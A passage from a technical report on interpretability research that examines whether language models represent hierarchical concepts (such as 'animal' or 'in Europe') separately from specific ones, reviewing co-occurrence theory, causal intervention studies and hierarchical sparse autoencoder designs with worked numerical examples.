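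The remaining evidence suggests that a general direction is more than an observer's summary, at least for many WordNet concepts in the output vocabulary, because sibling concepts share more than averaging unrelated vectors would produce. This does not favour separate storage over bundled storage, since "dog" and "cat" share a component in both of the imaginary models from the start of the report. The shared component also need not come from anything like a taxonomy. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* attributes the geometry to which words tend to appear together.

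## Hierarchical geometry from word co-occurrence

Nava and Wyart, in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, observe that words close together in WordNet's hierarchy also tend to appear near each other in text. For example, "tree" appears near "plant" more often than near "organism". They argue that this tendency is enough to produce the near-right angles that Park and colleagues found, without any special mechanism for hierarchies.

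### From word counts to directions

The theory concerns word2vec, a method from 2013 that gives each word a single vector based on which other words occur near it. Let Pᵢⱼ be the probability that words i and j occur close together, and let Pᵢ and Pⱼ be the frequencies of the two words. The theory uses a matrix M with one entry for each pair of words:

Mᵢⱼ = (Pᵢⱼ − PᵢPⱼ) / ½(Pᵢⱼ + PᵢPⱼ)

The entry is zero if the two words occur together as often as expected by chance, and positive if they occur together more often. It can't go above 2.

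An eigenvector of M assigns each word a number such that multiplying the list of numbers by M only rescales it, by a factor called the eigenvalue. *Closed-Form Training Dynamics Reveal Learned Features and Linear Structure in Word2Vec-like Models* (Karkada, Simon and colleagues, 2025) solves a close approximation of word2vec's training and shows that the eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues become the coordinates of the word vectors. Each of a word's coordinates is its number in one eigenvector times the square root of that eigenvector's eigenvalue. Embeddings have far fewer dimensions than there are words, so they keep only the strongest patterns in M.

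Nava and Wyart calculated M from English Wikipedia and found that its average value falls steadily with the number of steps between two words in WordNet. For words d steps apart, they fitted the curve

f(d) = 1.967 e^(−1.235d)

On this curve, a parent and child (one step apart) occur together about 1.8 times as often as expected by chance. The ratio is about 1.2 for siblings (two steps) and barely above 1 for words four steps apart. The decline also appears among pairs whose nearest common ancestor is at the same depth, so it doesn't arise only because closer words share a more specific ancestor. The curve shows averages, and the theory leaves out how individual pairs deviate from them.

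### Why the broad split comes first

In an example tree of seven words, "organism" has the children "plant" and "animal", "plant" has "flower" and "tree", and "animal" has "bird" and "fish". We assume that each entry of M depends only on the distance between the two words in the tree.

The vector with +1 for "bird", −1 for "fish" and zero for every other word is an eigenvector of M. Every other word, such as "animal", is equally far from "bird" and "fish", so their contributions to it cancel when M multiplies the vector. Only "bird" and "fish" keep non-zero values, which are still equal and opposite. This holds because swapping "bird" and "fish" changes no distances in the tree. Swapping the whole animal branch with the whole plant branch doesn't change any either, so M also has eigenvectors that contrast the two branches.

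The first theorem generalises this to full binary trees, in which every word above the bottom level has two children. Each eigenvector can be chosen so that it either depends only on a word's depth, or contrasts the two branches below one word and is zero everywhere else.

The second theorem orders them by eigenvalue. If all the entries of M are positive, the largest eigenvalue belongs to a depth pattern in which every word has the same sign, so it does not distinguish the branches. Each branching point has a strongest contrast, whose eigenvalue is at least as large for a high branching point as for a lower one. This ordering requires only that M depend on distance. The decay ensures that the strongest contrast puts each whole branch on its own side.

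With the fitted curve, f(0) to f(4) are 1.967, 0.572, 0.166, 0.048 and 0.014. The eigenvalue for bird against fish is

f(0) − f(2) = 1.80

The animal–plant contrast can involve the words "animal" and "plant", their children, or both. Its eigenvalues therefore come from a 2 × 2 matrix with these entries:

- "animal" against "plant": f(0) − f(2) = 1.80
- the animal children against the plant children: f(0) + f(2) − 2f(4) = 2.11
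- the link between the two contrasts: √2(f(1) − f(3)) = 0.74

The eigenvalues are 2.71 and 1.20. The first entry is the same 1.80 as for the split between bird and fish, so the matrix for the broad split contains the matrix for the fine split as its corner. Extending a symmetric matrix in this way never lowers its largest eigenvalue, which is how the theorem establishes the order in trees of any depth.

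| Eigenvalue | Pattern |
|---|---|
| 3.47 | All seven words on the same side |
| 2.71 | Animal branch against plant branch |
| 1.80 | "Bird" against "fish" |
| 1.80 | "Flower" against "tree" |
| 1.73 | "Organism" against the four most specific words, mainly |
| 1.20 | "Animal", "flower" and "tree" against "plant", "bird" and "fish" |
| 1.06 | "Plant" and "animal" against the levels above and below |

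The second coordinate is 0.74 for "animal" and 0.64 for both "bird" and "fish". The plant words have the matching negative values, and "organism" is at zero. A two-dimensional embedding would separate animals from plants but give "bird" and "fish" the same vector.

### Tests on WordNet subtrees

To test this beyond one example, Nava and Wyart needed many regular trees of real words. They chose one word for each WordNet concept, favouring words with a single dominant meaning, and kept only those that are single tokens in Gemma 2B, which left 11,735 words. They gave each concept one parent and skipped concepts without a suitable word, so a concept's parent in their tree may be several levels above it in WordNet.

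They then sampled up to 5,000 binary trees of 15 words for each root. They calculated the word2vec vectors directly from the eigenvectors of M, using 2,048 dimensions to match Gemma 2B, and compared both sets of vectors with the theory.

Comparing eigenvectors one at a time would be unreliable. Bird against fish and flower against tree have the same eigenvalue, so any mixture of the two is an equally good eigenvector, and a little noise decides which mixture appears. The researchers instead compared the spaces spanned by the top k eigenvectors:

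g(k) = (1/k) ‖UₖᵀVₖ‖²

Here the columns of Uₖ are the top k eigenvectors of the observed dot products between word vectors, and the columns of Vₖ are the predicted eigenvectors. The result is 1 if the two spaces coincide, and k/15 on average if the observed space is random. Adding up the excess over k/15 for every k gives a score that averages 0 for a random space and is 7 for a perfect match.

Word2vec vectors and Gemma's whitened unembedding vectors both matched the theory much better than shuffled vectors did, for trees of organisms, trees about cognition and trees from the other available roots. One shuffle reassigned vectors across the whole vocabulary. A stricter one kept each tree's 15 vectors and only changed their positions, and the real trees still did better. The stricter control is needed because the top eigenvector has the same sign for every word, so any group of similar vectors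 could match that part of the prediction, even in the wrong order.

The result also held with a power law in place of the exponential curve, and without whitening. Its main weakness is coverage, since only 21 roots had enough descendants to form a 15-word tree. With seven-word trees the number rose to 144, and most of them beat the stricter shuffle. The theory also covers regular trees with more than two children per word, but WordNet is irregular, and for irregular trees the separation into neat contrasts is only approximate.

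### Right angles from a distance curve

Nava and Wyart also repeated Park and colleagues' test of whether the difference between a child concept's vector and its parent's is perpendicular to the parent's vector. They used Gemma's unembedding vectors and idealised vectors built from the fitted curve, and kept the separate 70% samples of words. The cosine similarities were close to zero for both sets of vectors, but clearly nonzero with random parents and with shuffled vectors.

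The seven-word tree gives an idea of how close to expect. Let the concept vector for "animal" be the average of the vectors for "animal", "bird" and "fish", and let the concept "bird" contain only its own word. Then

- "bird" · "animal" = (f(0) + f(1) + f(2))/3 = 0.90
- "animal" · "animal" = (3f(0) + 4f(1) + 2f(2))/9 = 0.95

The child difference has a cosine similarity of about −0.04 with the parent, which is an angle of roughly 93 degrees. The theory therefore predicts angles only near 90 degrees, even without noise, whereas Park and colleagues' theorem requires exact right angles for ideal concept vectors.

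The word lists in this small example are nested, so the test with separate samples is more informative. Repeated word forms can't explain why the angle persists in the idealised vectors, because those vectors have one word per concept.

The researchers made the idealised vectors by applying a curve to distances in WordNet, though, so the hierarchy was an input. They did not use the Wikipedia counts for individual pairs. The test shows that near-right angles follow from any similarity that declines in this way with tree distance, whatever caused the decline. The connection to actual text comes from the average decay in Wikipedia and from the matches in the previous tests.

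### The order in which networks learn

In an older theory, the same coarse-to-fine structure appears over the course of training. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2018), in *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks*, studied a network that receives an item, such as a canary, and learns to predict its properties. The network has two layers of weights and no nonlinear steps, so the equations for its learning can be solved exactly.

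They used a singular value decomposition, which breaks the table of items and properties into independent patterns. Each pattern links a contrast between items to a contrast between properties, and its singular value s measures its strength. Starting from very small weights, the network learns a pattern in a time of about

t = (τ/s) ln(s/ε)

where τ sets the speed of learning and ε is the pattern's initial size. Stronger patterns come first, and in data generated from a tree the broad distinctions are usually the stronger ones. In a network with a single layer of weights, the time is τ ln(s/ε), so all the patterns arrive at nearly the same time. The order therefore depends on having more than one layer as well as on the data.

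For example, suppose that canaries, salmon, oaks and roses all grow, the two animals move, the two plants have roots, and each item has one property of its own, such as flying for the canary. The contrast between animals and plants has a singular value of √3, about 1.73, and the contrast between canary and salmon has a singular value of 1. The network learns to separate animals from plants in roughly 60% of the time it needs to separate the canary from the salmon.

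When the network has learned what all four items share and how animals differ from plants, but not how the two animals differ, it wrongly predicts "can fly" with a value of 0.5 for both canary and salmon. The value for salmon returns to zero only when the network learns the difference between the two animals. Saxe and colleagues compare such errors to young children's false beliefs, such as the belief that worms have bones.

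Both theories apply to word2vec. The solution by Karkada, Simon and colleagues has the same form, and a pattern with eigenvalue λ takes a time of about 1/λ to learn, up to a logarithmic factor. In the seven-word tree, the vectors would take about two-thirds as long to separate animals from plants as to separate birds from fish. *Geometry of Semantics in Next-Token Prediction* (2025) extends this kind of analysis to a simplified model of next-token prediction. It also describes a weighting of the training loss that makes the model learn all the patterns simultaneously.

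Broad distinctions therefore don't have to come first. Saxe and colleagues describe another exception, where groups at an intermediate level, such as birds and fish, are so different that their similarity is negative. The strongest pattern can then be at that level instead of the one above. They suggest this is one reason people tend to learn and use the name "bird" more readily than "animal" or "robin".

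### Whether a statistical origin rules out a mechanism

Nava and Wyart claim that hierarchical geometry need not reflect a mechanism specific to hierarchies. Their evidence supports this well, because the geometry appears in word2vec vectors, which are only a compressed table of word counts. They also conclude, more boldly, that such organisation "may be useful for function, but is not driven by it". Their tests don't establish this for Gemma. They show that word statistics alone can produce the geometry in word2vec and that Gemma's vocabulary has a similar geometry, but Gemma's could have arisen another way. The researchers acknowledge that nobody has extended the theory to the training of transformers, the type of network behind modern language models.

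Even if the bolder claim is right about the origin, it doesn't settle whether the model uses the general direction. In the network that Saxe and colleagues studied, every pattern comes from the statistics of the data, and the output layer uses all of them. Removing the animal–plant pattern from the trained network in the example above changes its prediction for "can move" to 0.5 for all four items, so that prediction no longer distinguishes animals from plants. But its predictions for "can fly" still differ by 1 between canary and salmon. Removing the general distinction leaves the specific one intact, as expected if the two are stored separately.

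*Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) explains why real language models arrange the months of the year in a circle. How often two months occur together depends mainly on the time between them, so shifting every month by the same amount changes these statistics little. This symmetry makes the eigenvectors waves, just as the symmetry under swapping branches makes them contrasts, and the two slowest waves trace a circle. The circle also originates in word statistics, but the paper cites evidence that language models use such structure for calculations like finding the month five months after November. Nava and Wyart co-wrote this paper, so their own earlier work allows for geometry that begins in word counts and that a model then uses.

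The same paper suggests that such geometry can be robust. When the researchers removed all co-occurrences between months from the Wikipedia statistics, the months still formed a circle in the right order. Seasonal words were enough to preserve the circle, since "ski", for example, occurs more with "December" than with "August". A general direction for animals might be supported in the same way, with "dog" and "cat" staying close because both occur near words such as "fur". The direction would then be more than an average over a list of animal names, but the researchers did not run the equivalent test for a hierarchy.

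The co-occurrence theory can't distinguish the two imaginary models from the start of the report, because it predicts only the dot products between word vectors, which are the same in both. It also gives each word one fixed vector, while the activations in which researchers find absorption depend on the surrounding text. For example, "May" is both a month and a verb. When a prompt makes clear that it means the month, the months form a better circle as the activations pass through the model's layers, and word counts alone don't explain this. Nava and Wyart also tested the middle layers of Gemma 2B and a small Llama model, giving each model single words without context. The predicted hierarchy was still detectable, but much weaker than in the unembedding vectors.

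## Hierarchy inside the model's layers, and whether the model uses it

The geometry of the output vocabulary doesn't show how a model stores "animal" or "in Europe" in its intermediate layers, where researchers usually train SAEs. Finding that out requires testing whether the activations there contain a general component that can change independently of the specific one, and whether later layers respond to the general component.

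### Parents and siblings at every layer

In *Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities*, Shang, Tang and colleagues studied 44 pretrained models (25 image, 19 language). They took concepts from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images, represented each concept by the average of its members, and whitened the activations. The pattern described earlier held at every layer. Cosine similarity was about 0.72 between child and parent, about zero between the child difference and the parent, and about −0.30 between siblings' differences.

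The paper does not specify whether a parent's members include its children's. If they do, set inclusion alone could produce the right angle, as it did for shuffled word lists. The vector lengths suggest that they might. The child vector minus the parent vector is perpendicular to the parent only if the child's projection onto the parent is as long as the parent, so a typical parent vector must be about 0.72 times as long as a child's. When the researchers replaced the parent with a random concept, the child's similarity to that concept was 0, and the difference's similarity to it was −0.71, the value for vectors of equal length. Parents therefore seem to be shorter than ordinary concepts. Averaging over more varied members shortens a vector, so a parent that included all its children's members would be short. But a parent with a varied set of its own members would be short too, so the null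 values for averaged parents may not apply.

The similarity between two siblings doesn't depend on how anyone estimated the parent, and the published averages are enough to work it out roughly. If a child's vector has length 1, the parent's squared length is 0.72², or 0.518, and each difference has a squared length of 1 − 0.518 = 0.482. The cosine similarity between siblings is then

0.518 − 0.30 × 0.482 ≈ 0.37

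Unrelated concepts have a similarity of about zero, so sibling concepts share something inside the layers as well as in the output vocabulary. As before, this counts against the summary-only view but is consistent with both separate and bundled storage.

A single averaged vector also hides how much a concept varies with context. Hu, Niu and Varma (2026), in *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry*, put about 1,000 words into a neutral prompt and into prompts about, for example, the word's category or a typical situation. Each word's activation moved in its own direction between prompts, and the strongest direction accounted for only 7% to 15% of the variation in these movements. A parent direction that works in one kind of prompt may therefore be less accurate in another.

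### A linear map from child to parent

Interventions can show whether such directions affect a model's answers. Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues, in *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, developed a method for this called Linear Hierarchical Encoding (LHE). A prompt gives the model a child, such as "Osaka", and the model has to name its parent, "Japan". Let s be the activation at the last token of "Osaka" in an earlier layer, and let o be the average activation over the tokens of "Japan" in a later layer. The model's computation from s to o is not linear, but LHE approximates it as

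o ≈ Ws + b

The matrix W is a Jacobian averaged over eight examples. The Jacobian records how much each number in o changes when each number in s changes slightly. The term b is the average remainder. The researchers estimated a separate map for each domain and depth, such as one for the step from city to country and another for the step from country to region.

They then ran each map backwards to obtain a vector for the parent:

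v = average of W†(o − b), rescaled to length 1

Here W† is a low-rank pseudo-inverse, which reverses W only along the directions that affect o most. For example, suppose one coordinate of s holds a city's country and another holds its size, and the later layer uses only the country. Averaging s over large Japanese cities would give a vector that contains both "in Japan" and "large". The inverse map would return a vector with zero in the size coordinate, because changing the size has no effect on o.

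The researchers applied LHE to locations, people's occupations, organizations, organisms and research topics. They kept only the cases in which the model picked the correct parent from a list of options. They also held out whole subtrees. For example, they estimated the location maps from Europe, the Americas and Oceania and tested them on Asia and Africa. This is much stricter than a random split of words, because a map tested on Osaka hasn't been fitted to other Japanese cities.

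They report two scores. Accuracy is the share of children whose activation has its largest dot product with the correct parent's vector. Causality measures the effect of an edit that replaces one parent with another:

h ← h + β‖h‖(v_new − v_old)

They made this edit at the child's last token in every layer, with β setting its strength. The edit succeeded if the model then gave the new parent a higher probability than the old one.

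The table shows the results for Llama 3.1 8B. One baseline uses the average activation of a parent's children as the parent's vector. The other is a support vector machine (SVM), a linear classifier. The researchers trained it on some of the test data because it can't predict categories missing from its training data.

| Domain | Accuracy: average | Accuracy: SVM | Accuracy: LHE | Causality: average | Causality: SVM | Causality: LHE |
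|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Locations | 0.41 | 0.55 | 0.68 | 0.42 | 0.58 | 0.67 |
| Research topics | 0.29 | 0.36 | 0.52 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.35 |
| People | 0.47 | 0.63 | 0.89 | 0.10 | 0.32 | 0.65 |
| Organizations | 0.35 | 0.72 | 0.93 | 0.07 | 0.35 | 0.57 |
| Organisms | 0.44 | 0.55 | 0.72 | 0.18 | 0.28 | 0.57 |

The comparison with averages bears on the summary-only view, which holds that a parent direction is an average of its children. In this table, the model responded much more to the vectors from LHE, but the gap depends on the prompt. In the smaller Llama 3.2 3B, averages scored 0.43 for causality on locations and LHE scored 0.62. When the researchers replaced the list of options with plain sentences such as "Osaka is part of", the scores rose to 0.74 for averages and 0.83 for LHE. A simple average evidently contains much of what the model responds to.

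### Where the interventions fail

The researchers also compared four models on cases that all of them had answered correctly. Accuracy ranged from 0.53 to 0.98. Causality varied more, from 0.12 to 0.75, and was lowest for research topics, where no model scored above 0.19, perhaps partly because research topics often fit more than one parent. For example, LHE correctly placed "Information Retrieval and Search Behavior" under computer science, but chose social sciences as the broader field instead of physical sciences.

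Qwen3 14B, the largest of the four models, had low causality scores in other domains too: 0.12 on organisms and 0.25 on people, although its accuracy scores were 0.80 and 0.85. Sakata and colleagues suggest that the representations behind this model's answers may not be linear. The edit may instead suit this model poorly. The vectors came from layer 25 of 40, but the researchers added them at every layer, and a direction may not have the same effect in layer 5 as in layer 25. On this model's own full test set, averages did slightly better than LHE on locations (0.55 against 0.53) and organisms (0.15 against 0.12).

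Similarly, when the researchers estimated a map in one domain and tested it in another, accuracy often stayed fairly high but causality fell sharply, and for some pairs of domains the edits almost never worked. The directions in the child's activation that most affected the later layer also overlapped less between domains than within one. This suggests that the models have no single "parent" direction that works for both places and people.

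Within a domain, the scores were highest when the inverse map used about 150 to 250 dimensions, which is few compared with the 4,096 in Llama 3.1 8B. The researchers describe the hierarchy as occupying a low-dimensional subspace. But the map from cities to countries has to distinguish up to 168 countries, so the number of dimensions may partly reflect the number of parent concepts.

Sakata and colleagues also conclude that hierarchies in different domains have similar shapes. They used persistent homology, which records how clusters and loops appear and disappear as one connects points over increasing distances. The average distance between the records of two hierarchies was 1.88, compared with 4.87 between a hierarchy and nouns from ordinary texts such as film reviews. Some of this difference may come from how the points were processed instead of the hierarchy, because the hierarchies' points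 were concept vectors of length 1 from the inverse map, while the nouns' points were activations straight from the model.

### What swapping a parent tests

After one successful edit, Llama 3.1 8B classified the baseball player Hank Aaron as a soccer player. This shows that the vectors influence the answer, but the model may no longer have represented Hank Aaron. An edit that replaced him with a soccer player would have produced the same answer, and the researchers didn't ask the model anything else about him.

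The criterion for success is also fairly weak. An edit passes if the new parent becomes more probable than the old one, even though a third parent may be more probable than either. An edit could therefore pass partly by damaging the child's representation and making the old parent less probable.

So the causality scores, like the interventions in *HiPACE*, don't show whether the parent can change while the child stays the same.

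Some decoding errors seem to offer indirect evidence on this. LHE placed the Chinese city of Leping in India but gave the correct region, Eastern Asia. For dolphins, it correctly chose Cetacea, the group containing whales and dolphins, but chose fish instead of mammals. If both predictions in each case came from one activation, the decoder could not have derived the general category from the specific one.

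But as the method is defined, each map connects a concept only to its immediate parent. The prediction of Eastern Asia would then start from the activation for "China", and would not show what the activation for "Leping" contains. The errors also come from the decoder, since the researchers had already removed the cases that the model itself got wrong. And even if both predictions came from one activation, two separately estimated maps can make different errors when the model stores the levels together. These mixed errors are therefore very weak evidence that the model stores the levels separately.

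### Changing the continent and keeping the country

Cities allow a much better test. Being in France implies being in Europe, so "in Europe" is the parent and "in France" is the child, and researchers can ask a model about each in a separate prompt. The *RAVEL* benchmark (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) includes 3,552 cities and six of their attributes, such as country, continent and language.

The benchmark uses interchange interventions. Researchers run the model on a second city, such as Tokyo, and copy part of its activation into the activation for Paris. If they copy only the part that holds the continent, the model should say that Paris is in Asia but still say that it is in France. The benchmark scores each method on

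- Cause, the share of cases in which the chosen attribute takes the second city's value
- Iso, the share in which the other attributes keep their original values
- Disentangle, the average of the two

The causality score in LHE resembles the Cause score alone. Replacing the whole activation for Paris with the one for Tokyo should give a high Cause score, but it also changes everything else about Paris. In Llama 2 7B, an older model, this edit had a Disentangle score of only 40.5% across all entity types in the benchmark.

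Suppose a model with bundled storage has one unit for each country and computes the continent from whichever unit is active. No edit to the city's activation could make this model answer both "France" and "Asia", because the continent stays Europe while the France unit is active, and activating the Japan unit instead would also change the country. An edit that produces both answers would therefore rule out this form of bundled storage.

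Huang and colleagues searched for suitable subspaces with distributed alignment search (DAS), which learns directions by repeatedly making the intervention and checking the model's answers. When they trained it only to change one attribute, the edits also tended to change the continent. That training did nothing to discourage side effects, so the result doesn't show that the continent is inseparable from the other attributes. When they also trained DAS to preserve the other attributes, it isolated the continent much better, but country and language remained hard to separate.

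They tested these subspaces on cities they hadn't used to find the subspaces. The separation became clearer in later layers. For edits to the country, the Iso score rose from 0.5 at layer 8 to 0.8 at layer 16, halfway through the model. The activations used to train a dictionary might therefore be more entangled in an early layer than in a middle one. *MIB* (2025), a later benchmark that treats country, continent and language as separate variables, also reports that they can generally be located and separated.

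In *Evaluating Open-Source Sparse Autoencoders on Disentangling Factual Knowledge in GPT-2 Small*, Chaudhary and Geiger (2024) focused on country and continent. They compared DAS with edits to selected neurons and to selected latents from four SAEs. The table shows the share of correct answers at layer 1. An answer is correct if the targeted attribute changed to the new city's value or the other attribute stayed the same.

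| Attribute to change | Method | Continent correct | Country correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continent | DAS | 94% | 99% |
| Continent | Neurons | 48% | 97% |
| Continent | Best SAE | 49% | 97% |
| Country | DAS | 93% | 94% |
| Country | Neurons | 46% | 96% |
| Country | Best SAE | 51% | 95% |

DAS could change the parent and keep the child in nearly every case, and could also do the reverse. Results at layer 5 were similar. These findings are the strongest evidence so far that a model can represent a general property separately from a specific one that implies it.

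The SAEs did much worse. Selected latents from the best one, which OpenAI trained, had a Disentangle score of 73% for changes to the continent, almost the same as neurons. Much of that score may not have required separating the continent from the country. An edit that does nothing keeps every country correct, and it also gets the continent right whenever the two cities share one. If 45% of the pairs shared a continent, this edit would score between 72% and 73%.

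GPT-2 small still answered 95% of the questions correctly with the activations rebuilt from this dictionary, so the information was still there, but the latents didn't divide it into country and continent. Absorption could cause this, for example if a latent for Paris supplied both "in France" and "in Europe", but Chaudhary and Geiger did not measure absorption. The other three SAEs had lower scores, and some also lost much of the model's knowledge of the cities.

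### How general the separate part is

A model could have a separate subspace for continents without having a general "Europe" direction. In GPT-2 small, the continent subspace took up 21% of the dimensions at layer 1, or about 160 of 768, and the country subspace took up 76%. The experiment used only 40 cities, and the test reused the cities from training. 160 dimensions are enough to represent each city separately. The model could store one copy of the city's identity for questions about countries and another for questions about continents. Copying either one from Tokyo to Paris would then change only the matching answer, even though neither contains a general direction for Asia.

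Huang and colleagues tested on new cities, which makes it less likely that the method memorised particular cities but doesn't rule it out. If the model keeps two copies of every city's identity, swapping one copy would also work for a new city.

LHE, by contrast, uses the same parent vector for every child, but doesn't check whether this changes the child's other properties. An experiment could do both by adding the "Asia" vector minus the "Europe" vector to the representations of many European cities, then asking the model for each city's continent and country. If the continents changed and the countries didn't, a general direction would explain this much better than separate records for each city.

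*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* raises the concern that editing a learned subspace can change the answer through a pathway the model doesn't normally use. DAS searches for edits that produce the desired answers, so its success is more direct evidence of how a model can respond to an edited activation than of how it uses an unedited one.

Levels of location may be easier to separate than levels of category, because people often ask about a city's country and continent separately, whereas few texts treat "is an animal" as a fact about dogs that could have been different. *RAVEL* also includes physical objects, with biological category as one attribute, but the others are colour, size and texture. Changing a dog's category while keeping its colour wouldn't show that the model still represents a dog.

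### Whether later layers read the general part

LHE already provides some evidence about what information later layers use, because a Jacobian measures how sensitive those layers are to each direction in the child's activation. But LHE averages this sensitivity over examples, so a single component that responds to "in Japan" for every city could produce a similar average to a collection of components that each respond to one city.

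Experiments on attention heads, the separate units that make up attention, come closer to identifying a shared reader. *Latent Concept Disentanglement in Transformer-based Language Models* (2025) describes geography puzzles that give a city, landmark or university and ask for a capital or calling code, so the answer always depends on the country. In Gemma 2 27B, the researchers transferred the outputs of two small groups of heads from one kind of puzzle to another, for example from cities and capitals to landmarks and calling codes. In some combinations, this moved the answer for the first puzzle's country into the model's top ten predictions, or even to first place.

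This effect requires later components to use the transferred signal whether it came from a city or a landmark, and to answer a different question from the original one. This would be expected if the model has a general representation of the country. The effect was less consistent in other combinations, such as from universities and capitals to cities and calling codes, where it often levelled off or declined. The experiment also doesn't show which later weights use the signal, or whether they are unaffected by any details of the original city that come with it.

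The ablation on "short" is similar evidence for spelling, since the S component affected the answer and the rest of the latent didn't. For animals and other semantic categories, the evidence for a shared reader is more indirect. If a model uses a general component, a new fact about one member of a category might also affect the model's answers about other members. *Characterizing the Role of Similarity in the Property Inferences of Language Models* (2024) reports that models extend a category's properties to its members, but considers whether similarity between the nouns could explain this.

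Sobotka, Goliakova and colleagues (2026) studied such transfer in *Latent Taxonomies*. They invented eight entities and arranged them in a binary tree, where entities on the same branch shared properties. They then mixed sentences about these entities into the continued training of Pythia and OLMo 2 models. All the names and properties were made-up words, so the models could not have learned these facts before. When a model learned a new property for one entity, the property also became more likely for its sibling, more so than for entities on other branches. This difference disappeared when the researchers removed the shared properties from the training data.

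In OLMo 2 1B, clustering the entities' activations at layer 8 of 16 also recovered the tree perfectly after training, but not before, so the structure came from the training data, not the clustering method. But the researchers did not intervene on a parent direction, and overlap between siblings is enough to explain the transfer.

The example from the start of the report shows why. There, "dog" is v + d and "cat" is v + c, where v, d and c are orthogonal unit vectors. If a training step adds v + d to a unit's weights, the unit's response to "dog" rises by 2, and its response to "cat" rises by (v + d)·(v + c) = 1. The response to "cat" rises half as much as the response to "dog", even though no unit in the model represents "animal".

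Sobotka and colleagues also found that this transfer weakened with model size when they kept the amount of training data the same. They tested Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, and OLMo 2 models with 1 billion and 7 billion. The larger Pythia models memorised the individual facts faster, which may have reduced their reliance on what the entities had in common. More general training before the new facts made the transfer stronger. How much a model relies on shared information may therefore depend on both its size and its training, so results from GPT-2 small or Pythia-160m may not hold for much larger models.

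## Dictionaries built to contain a hierarchy

In GPT-2 small, edits to learned subspaces could change which continent the model assigned to a city without changing the country, but edits to the latents of ordinary SAEs did little better than edits to individual neurons. Several research groups have tried to produce better dictionaries by building a hierarchy into the training loss or the architecture. Some of these dictionaries contain parent latents that still fire on examples of the child concepts. How much this reveals about the model depends on whether the hierarchy came from the model's activations or from the dictionary's design.

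### Nested dictionaries

Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, put several dictionaries inside one another, like Russian dolls. The latents have a fixed order. The first m₁ latents must rebuild the activation without any help from the rest, the first m₂ must do the same, and so on up to the full dictionary. The main part of the loss is the sum of the errors:

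‖a − â₁‖² + ‖a − â₂‖² + … + ‖a − âₙ‖²

Here a is the activation and âᵢ is the reconstruction from the first mᵢ latents.

The earlier two-feature example shows why this discourages absorption. The activation was p in 20% of inputs and p + c in 5%. Suppose the inner level has only one latent, with direction p. If the latent fires on the child inputs, the inner level does not reconstruct c and its error there is 1. If absorption keeps the latent from firing on them, the inner level reconstructs nothing and the error is 2. Absorption therefore adds 0.05 to the average error. It also reduces the average number of active latents per input by 0.05 at each of the two levels. With a penalty at both levels, absorption lowers the total loss only if the penalty per active latent is above 0.5, whereas any penalty was enough with an ordinary loss.

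Nesting the levels protects a parent feature from absorption only if its child is in a later level. When both are in the innermost level, every reconstruction can use both, so the training loss penalizes absorption no more than it would without nesting.

Bussmann and colleagues first tested the design on a synthetic tree of features. In an ordinary SAE, the parent latent stopped firing when its child features were present, while in the Matryoshka SAE it kept firing. They then looked at a small model trained on children's stories. A dictionary with 300 latents had one for female words, but in a dictionary with 1,000 latents, the corresponding latent no longer fired on "Lily", which now had its own. A Matryoshka SAE with 25,000 latents had a latent for female names with no such gaps, as well as separate latents for "Lily" and "Sue".

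Their largest test used layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B and 65,536 latents in five levels, the smallest with 2,048. With an average of 40 active latents, the Matryoshka SAE had an absorption score of 0.05, against 0.49 for an ordinary SAE with the same kind of sparsity limit. It needed one latent per first letter, compared with three for the ordinary SAE. The Matryoshka SAE explained 70% of the variance in the activations instead of 72%, and took about 50% longer to train. When a language model judged how well short descriptions predicted each latent's firing, the two designs scored about the same.

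The low absorption score doesn't mean the parent activates at the right strength. Grandien and colleagues found that Matryoshka training reduces the cases where a parent doesn't activate at all, but strong child activations still tend to occur with weak parent activations. They suggest that fixing this may require less emphasis on sparsity.

### Child content in the parent latent

*Feature Hedging* describes a different fault in small dictionaries, seen earlier in the SAE with a single latent. If a dictionary has too few latents for its features, and some of them are correlated, a latent for one feature can lower the reconstruction error by also picking up part of another feature.

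The two-feature example again has the necessary numbers. Let the only latent point at an angle θ from p, tilted towards c. Its average error is

0.20 sin²θ + 0.05(1 − sin 2θ)

The first term is the error from adding some c on inputs that contain only p. The second is the error on child inputs, which falls as the latent tilts toward c. The total is lowest at a tilt of about 13 degrees, where the latent contains 24% as much c as p. *Feature Hedging* reports a ratio of about a quarter in a trained SAE with one latent and the same firing rates. Because c never occurs without p, adding c to the latent doesn't make it fire more often, so a stronger L1 penalty doesn't help.

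In a Matryoshka SAE, the inner latent must also work as part of the full dictionary. The table shows the average errors for an inner level with one latent and a full dictionary with two, excluding the sparsity penalty.

| First latent | Error of first latent alone | Error of both latents | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| p, silent on children | 0.100 | 0 | 0.100 |
| p, firing on children | 0.050 | 0 | 0.050 |
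| p with 12% as much c | 0.041 | 0.003 | 0.044 |
| p with 24% as much c | 0.038 | 0.011 | 0.049 |

The sum is lowest when the parent latent fires on every child but has a slightly wrong direction. An absorption score won't reveal this error. The latent responds more strongly to p + c than to p, so it looks like an especially reliable detector of the parent. Someone who used it to add "animal" to an activation would also add a little of whichever animals are common in the training data.

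Hedging doesn't require a hierarchy. When the two features in the single-latent experiment tended not to occur together, the latent included a negative component of the second feature. Finding part of a child feature in a parent latent therefore doesn't show that the model stores the two concepts together, since a narrow dictionary would mix them even if the model stored them separately.

To measure hedging in language models, the researchers trained an SAE, added 64 new latents and continued training. They compared it with a copy that received the same extra training without new latents. If the old latents had contained parts of features that now had their own latents, the old latents' decoder directions should have shifted along those of the new latents. They subtracted the shift expected along 64 random directions. They measured decoders because absorption changes the parent latent's encoder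 but not its decoder.

In Gemma 2 2B, they found hedging at every width from 128 to 65,536 latents, and it was far worse at 4,096 and below. The innermost level in Bussmann and colleagues' large test had 2,048 latents, which is within that range. They also added a single latent to an SAE, and it came to fire on stylesheet links in web pages. The old latent that lost most of the new latent's direction had responded to "rel", an HTML attribute that often appears in such links.

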